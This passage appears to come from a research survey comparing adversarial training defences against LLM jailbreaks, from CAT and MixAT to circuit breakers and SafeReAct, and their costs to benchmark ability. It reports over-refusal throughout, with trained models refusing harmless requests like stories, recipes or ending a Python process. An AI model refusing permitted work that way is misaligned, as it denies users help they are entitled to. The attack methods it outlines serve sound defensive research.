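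## Adversarial training on input embeddings and sampled prompts, 2024 to 2026

ReFAT saves computation by not searching for the worst attack. Another family of methods keeps the search but reduces the computation it needs by attacking the numerical embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The first of these methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT), dates from May 2024. Most of its successors build on it, mainly by changing the half of the training that uses harmful prompts.

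### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. The attack adjusts these vectors over ten rounds to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Training then makes that answer less likely and the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that" more likely. One attack takes 20 passes through the network, a tiny fraction of what R2D2 needs.

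CAT's retain term, called the "utility loss" in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) and other papers, is ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, with seven harmless examples for each harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues cut training texts to 256 tokens, about a sixth of an average UltraChat dialogue, so the model trains on little more than the openings of conversations. They also added cut-offs to the loss terms for harmful examples, because models trained too hard against harmful answers stopped answering harmless requests.

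They concede that training on utility data may shift a model's predictions on unrelated tasks. Their second method, CAPO, therefore uses no harmless data. If $y$ is the harmful answer and $\theta_0$ the original weights, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

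With $\beta=0.25$, the value Xhonneux and colleagues used for Gemma, the last term is 2. The loss reaches zero when the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer, under attack, are $e^2\approx 7.4$ times what they were in the original model without an attack, and training does not push them higher. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this keeps the model close to the original. But only harmful requests enter the loss, so it protects ordinary tasks only if this effect carries over to them.

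The table gives their scores. Harmless is a set of 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful training requests.

| Model and training | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B), original | 69.4 | 71.1 | 50.5 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
| CAT | 67.3 | 68.2 | 46.5 | 7.39 | 65 |
| CAPO | 67.2 | 71.6 | 45.2 | 7.53 | 90 |
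| Gemma-2B, original | 38.9 | 71.4 | 41.5 | 5.76 | 100 |
| CAT | 38.3 | 60.5 | 39.8 | 4.64 | 100 |
| CAPO | 37.5 | 68.8 | 37.1 | 4.58 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3 | 79.1 | 50.8 | 6.74 | 100 |
| CAT | 50.7 | 77.5 | 51.5 | 5.81 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3 | 80.2 | 52.5 | 7.28 | 100 |
| CAT | 56.7 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 5.51 | 99 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 43.2 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 6.27 | 97.5 |
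| CAT | 43.0 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 6.04 | 95 |

(The original table labels the retrained Zephyr model CAPO, but its attack results match those that the text gives for CAT.)

MT-Bench scores fell on every model, by 4% of the original score on Llama-2 and by 24% on Zephyr, so the abstract's claim that both methods maintain utility seems too strong. These losses are mostly much larger than the 0.1 to 0.3 points that Yu and colleagues measured for CAT. Refusals probably don't explain the losses, since Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr still answered almost all the Harmless requests.

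The attacks are not the only cause of lost ability. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on the CAPO objective without attacks, it lost 4.1 points on MMLU, compared with 2.2 when they included attacks. Gemma, also trained without attacks, lost almost nothing on MMLU and gained about ten points on each ARC test. Refusal training can hardly teach school science, so the ARC scores of such small models must partly reflect something other than knowledge.

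### Scores without the chat template

Xhonneux and colleagues ran MMLU and ARC without the chat template, the markers that software places around a user's message. They warn that this common practice can hide damage, because a model may refuse many requests when the template is present but behave normally without it. With the template, the original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. The CAPO models refused at most two.

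*MIXAT* reports Zephyr's scores with and without the chat template. R2D2 lowered MMLU from 56.2% to 56.1% without the template, but from 55.6% to 47.8% with it. CAT lowered ARC-Challenge by 4.1 points without the template and by 7.0 points with it. If the R2D2 model refused questions at the rate Xhonneux and colleagues counted, refusals would explain only about three of the eight points it lost on MMLU with the template, so it probably also answered less accurately.

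### Rephrased requests: MixAT

CAT attacks harmful requests only in their original wording. MixAT, introduced in *MIXAT* (2025), also attacks the embeddings of versions that another language model has rephrased with one of 40 persuasion strategies. On average, half of the training batches start from rephrased requests and half from the originals. Like CAT, MixAT fine-tunes the model on harmless data to protect its ordinary abilities.

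The table includes a version that trains on rephrased requests without attacking the embeddings. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

| Model and training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 81.0 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Rephrasing only | 82.3 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 81.4 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
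| Llama-3-8B, original | 79.1 | 49.1 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Rephrasing only | 81.1 | 51.9 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 100 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 80.4 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 85.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 83.8 | 57.8 | 77.7 | 85.3 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Rephrasing only | 84.8 | 58.7 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 95.0 | 71.6 |
| MixAT | 86.2 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 90.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 82.5 | 57.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 100 | 98.8 |
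| Rephrasing only | 84.0 | 58.9 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 100 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 83.9 | 59.4 | 80.7 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 47.2 |

Multiple-choice scores barely fell after MixAT training, and ARC-Easy scores rose on all four models. But MT-Bench scores fell by 7 points on Zephyr and by 15 to 23 points on the other three. Qwen2.5-32B, larger than almost any other model in this literature, lost 15 points, so size alone did not prevent the drop.

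Over-refusal could explain some of this, but it can't be the main cause. Three of the four MixAT models answered fewer than half of the safe XSTest questions. But after training on rephrased requests alone, Qwen2.5-32B answered 92% of them and all 40 Harmless requests, and it still lost almost 14 points on MT-Bench.

The fine-tuning on harmless data is a more likely cause of the lower scores. LAT with a KL penalty lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MT-Bench score by only 2.7 points, while rephrasing alone lowered it by 13.5. The LAT model was also slightly harder to attack, so weaker robustness doesn't explain its smaller drop. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' point that fine-tuning on poor data makes a strong model worse. However, the LAT run took 100 training steps and the rephrasing run took 300, which may also have contributed to the gap.

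The XSTest column is too noisy to rank methods. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the safe questions. Their MT-Bench scores stayed between 53.0 and 54.5, and their averages on the three multiple-choice tests stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%.

### Prompts sampled from a diffusion model: DAT

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods train on too narrow a range of harmful requests. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model can, because it can fill in missing text at any position. In distributional adversarial training (DAT), a diffusion model receives a harmful answer and writes 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues keep the 16 prompts that work best on the model they want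 to defend, then run CAT on those prompts.

They also replaced CAT's fine-tuning term with a KL penalty, for both DAT and their own CAT baseline.

| Model and training | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| CAT with KL penalty | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| DAT | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
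| CAT with KL penalty | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 | 54.4 |
| DAT | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 46.4 |

The penalty seems to help on MMLU. In the *MIXAT* tests, CAT with fine-tuning lowered Llama-3's score by 2.8 points and Qwen2.5-14B's by 1.2, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 with the penalty. Hu and colleagues also changed other details of CAT, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

On Qwen, DAT lost more than CAT on every test, including 4.6 points on ARC-Easy. Hu and colleagues tuned the settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, so tuning DAT directly might avoid some of this loss. Training on more varied harmful prompts did not seem to increase over-refusal. When Hu and colleagues increased the sampled prompts per behaviour from one to 16 on Llama-3, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%.

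### More weight on the hardest examples: WARDEN

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all harmful examples in a batch. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples on which the attack does best. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, their objective is equivalent, at a fixed $\tau$, to weighting that example's gradient by

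$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates training on the few hardest examples. WARDEN either learns the adjustable part of $\tau$ along with the model or recalculates it at every step. It handles harmless data the same way as the method it is added to, so WARDEN with CAPO still uses no harmless data.

Zhang and colleagues tested several combinations on each model. The table shows the lowest and highest score that any WARDEN version reached.

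| Test | Zephyr-7B before | with WARDEN | Mistral-7B before | with WARDEN | Llama-2-7B before | with WARDEN | Llama-3-8B before | with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 | 56.4–57.4 | 54.4 | 52.4–54.1 | 45.7 | 44.7–46.1 | 64.9 | 63.5–64.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.7 | 82.9–87.1 | 82.7 | 80.9–81.8 | 72.3 | 71.0–72.0 | 91.4 | 90.4–90.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.7 | 70.7–74.6 | 67.3 | 66.0–67.0 | 56.0 | 54.0–54.8 | 81.1 | 78.8–79.9 |
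| Harmless | 100 | 47.5–100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 65–100 |

Losses in multiple-choice accuracy are about the same as for the methods WARDEN builds on, but over-refusal varied much more. On Zephyr, the reweighting cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of Harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3, one version of CAT with WARDEN resisted every attack but answered only 65% of the Harmless requests. These are requests for stories and recipes, so much of the added robustness in these cases may be a greater tendency to refuse. The same reweighting caused no such drop for CAPO on Mistral or Llama-2, so the missing harmless data can't fully explain the over-refusal.

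### Learning from the model's own answers: adversarial self-distillation

All the methods so far, except some of the fine-tuning on harmless data, train the model to write a refusal that someone else chose. The fine-tuning loss is $-\log p$, so a token the model would write 90% of the time has a loss of 0.1, and one it would write 1% of the time has a loss of 4.6. Training on a target close to what the model would write anyway should therefore change the weights less than training on a stock sentence, and preserve more of the model's other abilities.

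Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, build a defence on this principle, though their main aim is to teach a model to turn back after it has begun a harmful answer. The model answers an attacked request $\tilde{x}$, and a frozen copy of it reads the plain request $x$, which it normally refuses. At each token of the answer $y$, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's:

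$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. The full loss also corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answer. The harmful-side loss counts only answers that an automatic judge rates harmful, so it does not penalize the model where it already answers safely. For harmless requests, the model generates its own answer to an UltraChat prompt, and the same kind of penalty keeps its probabilities near the copy's. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call this the benign anchor. For Llama-3, half of the anchor prompts are harmless requests that sound harmful.

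They repeat the procedure with fresh attacks, for five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B and seven on Llama-3-8B. The table also shows Akhondzadeh and colleagues' re-tests of the DAT models that Hu and colleagues released. The last column is the share of harmful behaviours for which at least one of five attacks worked.

| Model and training | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | XSTest (%) | Any attack (%) |
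|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 78.9 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 84.0 | 100 |
| DAT | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 44 |
| Self-distillation | 78.2 | 84.3 | 59.2 | 31.2 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.8 | 81.6 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| DAT | 63.1 | 80.9 | 51.7 | 42.4 | 47 |
| Self-distillation | 63.3 | 81.9 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 8 |

### Do gentler targets preserve more ability?

Self-distillation changed the models less in one respect. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how probable each model found a fixed set of texts as replies to harmful requests. On Qwen, DAT made its own stock refusal much more likely and lowered the log-probability of generic refusals by 45.5 per token, making them practically impossible. Self-distillation raised that log-probability by 0.75. Hu and colleagues had removed CAT's cut-offs, so part of DAT's drop may come from its unlimited push against harmful answers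 and the rest from the stock refusal.

The multiple-choice scores support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Self-distillation lost less than DAT in all six comparisons, even though it was harder to attack. On Llama-3 the gaps are one point or less, which means little because Hu and colleagues measured 63.9% on MMLU for the same DAT model that scored 63.1% in the re-test. The 2.7-point gap on ARC-Easy for Qwen is better evidence, though it comes from a single training run.

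Over-refusal did not improve. The self-distilled Qwen answered 31.2% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 50.0% for DAT. It refused 68% of the questions that use a harmless sense of a word like "kill", up from 8% before training. Some of these refusals were partial. For example, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for it.

The benign anchor may allow this because its reference is reset at the start of each round to a frozen copy of the model that the previous round produced. The anchor therefore limits drift within a round but doesn't pull the model back to the original. Over the five rounds, Qwen's XSTest compliance went from 84.0% to 70.0%, 40.0%, 25.6%, 33.6% and 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

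Akhondzadeh and colleagues also removed the anchor, in a one-round experiment on Llama-3 that compared self-distillation with fine-tuning.

| Llama-3-8B, one round | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | XSTest (%) | Any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 81.6 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Self-distillation, anchor | 63.9 | 81.4 | 52.9 | 75.6 | 98 |
| Self-distillation, no anchor | 63.0 | 81.4 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
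| Fine-tuning, anchor | 63.9 | 81.2 | 52.6 | 40.4 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning, no anchor | 63.5 | 81.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 | 4 |

This experiment compares two ways of learning from self-generated text, because the fine-tuned models also learned from the frozen copy's own answers. It therefore doesn't show whether self-generated targets work better than stock refusals. Self-distillation with the anchor kept far more compliance than fine-tuning did, but the comparison is uneven because self-distillation had hardly made the model robust after one round. None of these papers includes a test that changes only the refusal and keeps the attacks and harmless data the same.

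In the row without an anchor, the model refused every safe question in XSTest but scored within a point of the original model on MMLU and both ARC tests, so the refusals were barely reflected in the multiple-choice scores.

### Which abilities the papers tested

The next table shows which tests each paper ran. Each number is the largest drop from the original model's score, in points out of 100, for any model in the tables above. A blank means the paper reports no separate score.

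| Method | Year | Largest model | MMLU | ARC | MT-Bench | Harmless | XSTest | Arithmetic | Code | Tool use | Other languages | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 2024 | 7B | 3.6 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 32.5 | | | | | | |
| CAPO | 2024 | 3.8B | 2.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 7.5 | | | | | | |
| MixAT | 2025 | 32B | 2.1 | 1.2 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 58.8 | | | | | |
| DAT | 2026 | 14B | 1.6 | 4.6 | | | 28.4 | | | | | |
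| WARDEN | 2026 | 8B | 2.7 | 3.9 | | 52.5 | | | | | | |
| Self-distillation | 2026 | 14B | 0.7 | 1.5 | | | 52.8 | | | | | |

The set of tests has narrowed since 2024. The three 2026 papers dropped MT-Bench, the only test in the table that grades the quality of a model's writing and the one that showed the largest capability losses in the earlier papers. *MIXAT* notes that some MT-Bench prompts are ambiguous in intent, which adds noise, but a fall of 15 or 20 points is far too large for noise to explain.

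The missing scores matter most for DAT and self-distillation, which both replaced fine-tuning on harmless data with a KL penalty. That change is the most likely to prevent the MT-Bench losses seen with CAT and MixAT, but neither method has an MT-Bench score, so we can't tell whether it did.

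## Robustness training of reasoning models

Most of the models tested so far answer directly. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first. UltraChat doesn't contain such chains of thought, so when it is the retain set, the model's main ability is off-distribution.

The clearest test is in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), which applied circuit breakers to four open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, small Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text from its much larger R1. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, is a Qwen model with similar training.

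### Circuit breakers on four reasoning models

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. They also measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and XSTest, so the XSTest column does not measure over-refusal. SafeChain and SafeReAct are two other defences, and Li and colleagues developed SafeReAct. All figures are percentages.

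| Model and training | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B (Llama), original | 33 | 29 | 8 | 88 | 81 |
| Circuit breakers | 2 | 5 | 16 | 85 | 79 |
| SafeChain | 27 | 8 | 9 | 63 | 66 |
| SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | 80 |
| R1-7B (Qwen), original | 45 | 29 | 27 | 92 | 83 |
| Circuit breakers | 47 | 40 | 12 | 92 | 82 |
| SafeChain | 8 | 5 | 7 | 71 | 70 |
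| SafeReAct | 1 | 0 | 5 | 91 | 81 |
| OpenThinker-7B, original | 43 | 28 | 19 | 93 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 41 | 27 | 20 | 85 | 73 |
| SafeChain | 9 | 8 | 10 | 79 | 69 |
| SafeReAct | 0 | 0 | 4 | 91 | 76 |
| R1-14B (Qwen), original | 23 | 21 | 8 | 94 | 85 |
| Circuit breakers | 17 | 20 | 4 | 86 | 82 |
| SafeChain | 7 | 7 | 5 | 81 | 75 |
| SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 94 | 84 |

With circuit breakers, OpenThinker-7B and R1-14B each lost 8 points on GSM8K, which Li and colleagues describe as a drop of nearly 10%. The 2024 circuit-breaker models had kept their GSM8K scores. On the official test split, 8 points is about 105 more wrong answers, over six times the standard error. All four models also scored 1 to 5 points lower on MATH-500, though each of these losses could be due to chance.

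Larger losses in accuracy did not come with larger gains in safety. Circuit breakers clearly improved safety only on R1-8B, which lost 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500. The two models that lost 8 points on GSM8K hardly became safer, and R1-7B kept its arithmetic accuracy but answered more of the harmful AdvBench requests than before.

It is also odd that accuracy fell further on GSM8K than on MATH-500 for both of the worst-affected models. If the training had mainly damaged long reasoning, accuracy should have fallen more on the harder MATH-500 problems. The models may have started to skip their reasoning on easy problems, or to lapse into incoherent text on some of them, but Li and colleagues do not describe the wrong answers.

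In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues added safety text to the prompts of R1-8B and R1-7B in three ways, such as showing example refusals or reminding the model to behave responsibly. GSM8K accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points, even though the weights had not changed. An 8-point drop after fine-tuning could likewise come from a change in how the model approaches a problem, so none of these drops alone shows that a model lost skill.

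### Which retain set did the circuit breakers use?

Li and colleagues do not say which retain set they used for the circuit-breaker baseline, and this matters a lot for interpreting the result. For SafeReAct on reasoning models, they used LIMO, a collection of about 1,000 carefully written long solutions. They say only that the baseline used the same LoRA settings and layers. They suggest that it failed on the Qwen-based models because those models' answers differ from "Circuit Breaker's training set", which sounds like the original data of Zou and colleagues. If so, the retain set contained no long reasoning.

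In that case, a mismatched retain set could explain the whole loss, and SafeReAct may owe much of its advantage to LIMO. If the baseline did use LIMO, the result is stronger evidence against circuit breakers, because the models lost accuracy even with suitable examples to protect it. Running circuit breakers with each retain set would show whether the retain set caused the loss, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

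The baseline also differs from the published recipe in ways that could increase the damage. Li and colleagues rerouted activations at every fifth layer, up to layer 30 in R1-8B, rather than only at layers 10 and 20, and apparently trained for 300 steps instead of 150. The only model that became safer is also the only one built on Llama, the family for which Zou and colleagues had tuned the method most carefully. The losses may therefore come partly from settings that nobody had adjusted for Qwen.

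### SafeReAct

SafeReAct is based on the hypothesis that reasoning training suppresses a model's ability to refuse harmful requests without erasing it. To test this, Li and colleagues scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the inputs it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They then removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

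The pruned model is too damaged to use, but it can act as a target. Li and colleagues train small LoRA adapters so that, on a harmful request $x_s$, the full model's activations move towards those of the pruned model. The pruned model also sees a sentence reminding it not to produce harmful content. With $h_i$ for the activations at layer $i$ and $x_r$ for a LIMO example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\sum_i\big\|h_i(x_s)-h_i^{\text{pruned}}(x_s+\text{reminder})\big\|+c_r\sum_i\big\|h_i(x_r)-h_{0,i}(x_r)\big\|$$

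The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ follow the same schedule as in representation rerouting, and the retain term works in the same way. On harmful data, rerouting pushes activations away from their original positions without a target, while SafeReAct moves them toward activations that the model could already produce with some of its weights removed.

It lost at most 2 points on either test and cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench and AdvBench to 1% or less. However, the main table shows the most favourable setting. When Li and colleagues varied the overall loss weight $\alpha$, R1-7B scored 88%, 86%, 91% and 87% on GSM8K at values of 2, 5, 10 and 20, compared with 92% before training. The table uses 10, which was also the best value for R1-8B. At the other three values R1-7B lost 4 to 6 points, which is similar to the worst losses from circuit breakers. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with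 $\alpha$, so some of the difference is probably variation between runs. Li and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of repeating the experiments.

Matched retain data did not fully prevent the loss in medicine either. On a medical version of Llama-3-8B, with medical examples as the retain set, SafeReAct cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 66% to 6%, but accuracy on a medical exam fell from 77% to 74%. Li and colleagues also ran SafeReAct on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models but report only safety results for those.

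### Refusal training without attacks

SafeChain did much more harm than circuit breakers, and it involves no search for attacks and no rerouting. It is a set of about 50,000 requests with safe answers that R1 wrote, including the reasoning, and developers use it for ordinary fine-tuning. In the tests by Li and colleagues it lowered GSM8K by 13 to 25 points and MATH-500 by 9 to 15, even though they had mixed in extra reasoning problems to protect accuracy. (They name these as the s1k dataset in one place and LIMO in another.)

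Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, had already found that plain safety fine-tuning lowers reasoning scores. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, without a retain set. One version used SafeChain examples, and the other used DirectRefusal, in which every answer has the same short thought followed by a refusal.

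| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

After DirectRefusal training, the model scored below the Qwen model it was built from on all three tests, so it lost all the gains from its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. The AIME results call for some caution because the test has only 30 problems, of which the original model solved 12 and the SafeChain version solved 9. The DirectRefusal version solved 4, and its losses on the two larger tests are far too large to be due to chance.

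Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other 32-billion-parameter models. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of both by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the R1 distillation's accuracy by only 1 point, and they suggest this is because R1 also wrote the SafeChain answers, so the model was training on text like its own. SafeChain lowered the LIMO-trained model's accuracy by 8 points without making it safer (29.5% harmful answers before, 30.5% after). Circuit breakers similarly lowered OpenThinker-7B's accuracy with hardly any gain in safety.

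Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that R1's distillations keep their abilities when the training examples are in R1's own style. Their three R1 models lost 13, 21 and 25 points on GSM8K after SafeChain training, and OpenThinker lost 14. But Li and colleagues used about fifty times as many examples as Huang and colleagues, and enough training may damage a model's abilities even when the examples are in a familiar style.

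### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the style explanation directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. (This group is different from the one that developed DeepRefusal and shares an author with *Safety Tax*.) They took three existing safety datasets and had s1.1-7B, the model they planned to train, rewrite each chain of thought and answer in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. Then they fine-tuned the model on the original and rewritten datasets with identical settings.

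The other two datasets are STAR-1, in which the model reasons through safety policies, and R1-Act, in which it works out what the user wants, judges whether the request is harmful, and then decides how to answer. The last column gives the average share of safe answers across three tests.

| s1.1-7B trained on | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Average (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
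| Nothing (original) | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, reworded | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-Act | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-Act, reworded | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

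Rewording recovered about three quarters of the average loss for DirectRefusal, a little over half for R1-Act, and a fifth for STAR-1. Style seems to explain a large part of the loss, but models trained on the reworded versions still scored 9 to 15 points lower than before safety training. Rewording DirectRefusal raised s1.1-32B's average from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training. It made no difference on AIME, where the model solved 6 problems with either version and 8 before safety training.

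*R1-Act* (2025) had reported a much better outcome, with 1,000 examples and 90 minutes of training on one GPU making models safe while preserving their reasoning performance. The difference may lie in the training settings. Xie and colleagues were promoting a fix, so they had little reason to look for gentler settings.

Some of the drop in the table probably comes from refusals and unusable answers rather than lost ability. A model that guessed would get about 25% on GPQA and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly offers ten options, so a score of 4.3% suggests that many answers were unusable or refusals. Xie and colleagues found that the model trained on DirectRefusal answered only 49.8% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 100% for the original. They also noticed that the trained models kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they say explains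 why the models' answers to MATH-500 problems overlapped so little with the original model's. If the models were refusing maths problems, over-refusal accounts for part of the drop.

Xie and colleagues also argue that models lose more accuracy the further they shift from the original model. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured the shift by comparing answers to MATH-500, and a model that gives similar answers to the original there will get a similar score. They provide better evidence in an experiment where they kept the training set at 600 examples and raised the share of reworded ones from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

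The measured damage also varies a lot between tests of the same recipe. Huang et al. and Xie et al. both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five epochs with the same learning rate. Both measured 35.4% accuracy on GPQA, but on MATH-500 Huang et al. measured 48.8% and Xie et al. measured 74.4%.

A separate team, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), got similar results in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* by having models correct their own reasoning. They found that reasoning models often identify a request as harmful and then justify answering it. They had each model either rewrite the part of its reasoning where this happened (recomposition) or add a self-check at the end (backtracking), then fine-tuned the model on the result. The figures for harmful answers are averages over five safety tests.

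| Model and training | GPQA (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 57.3 | 77.5 | 97.6 | 41.7 |
| STAR-1 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 96.4 | 16.2 |
| SafeKey | 41.9 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 9.4 |
| Backtracking | 54.3 | 77.5 | 97.4 | 11.5 |
| Recomposition | 56.8 | 76.3 | 92.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 65.7 | 81.7 | 97.6 | 39.8 |
| STAR-1 | 54.6 | 72.9 | 85.2 | 14.9 |
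| SafeKey | 54.3 | 71.7 | 86.8 | 9.6 |
| Backtracking | 61.6 | 77.1 | 97.4 | 9.9 |
| Recomposition | 62.4 | 82.1 | 97.6 | 6.1 |

The two self-corrected versions lost at most 5 points on any test, and they were about as safe as the SafeKey version or safer. SafeKey lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 15 points in these tests, although *SafeKey* (2025) describes the method as maintaining general abilities. STAR-1 lowered the MATH-500 score by 1.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 12.4 points at 32 billion, so large reasoning models are not necessarily immune to such losses.

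### Two explanations for the lost accuracy

Adversarial pressure may damage reasoning, because perturbing a model's activations, or training it to refuse while they are perturbed, might disturb features that it also uses to solve problems. The damage may instead come from fine-tuning on answers that are short or in a style unlike the model's own, whether or not the training includes an attack.

The experiments above show that safety training can lower a reasoning model's scores even without an attack. Plain refusal training lowered scores by more than circuit breakers did, and changing only the wording of the training data recovered much of the loss. It is still unknown whether adding an attack does further harm, because no one has trained a reasoning model on the same refusals with and without one. The experiments also don't separate the effect of length from that of style, because rewording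 DirectRefusal replaced a short, fixed thought with one the model wrote.

Both terms of the circuit-breaker training loss act only on activations and never train a model to write any particular answer. The drop in ability after this training therefore can't come from the model learning UltraChat's style in the way that a fine-tuned model does. An UltraChat retain set could still leave the activations behind long reasoning unprotected, and the remedy for that is long-reasoning examples like those in LIMO, not reworded refusals.

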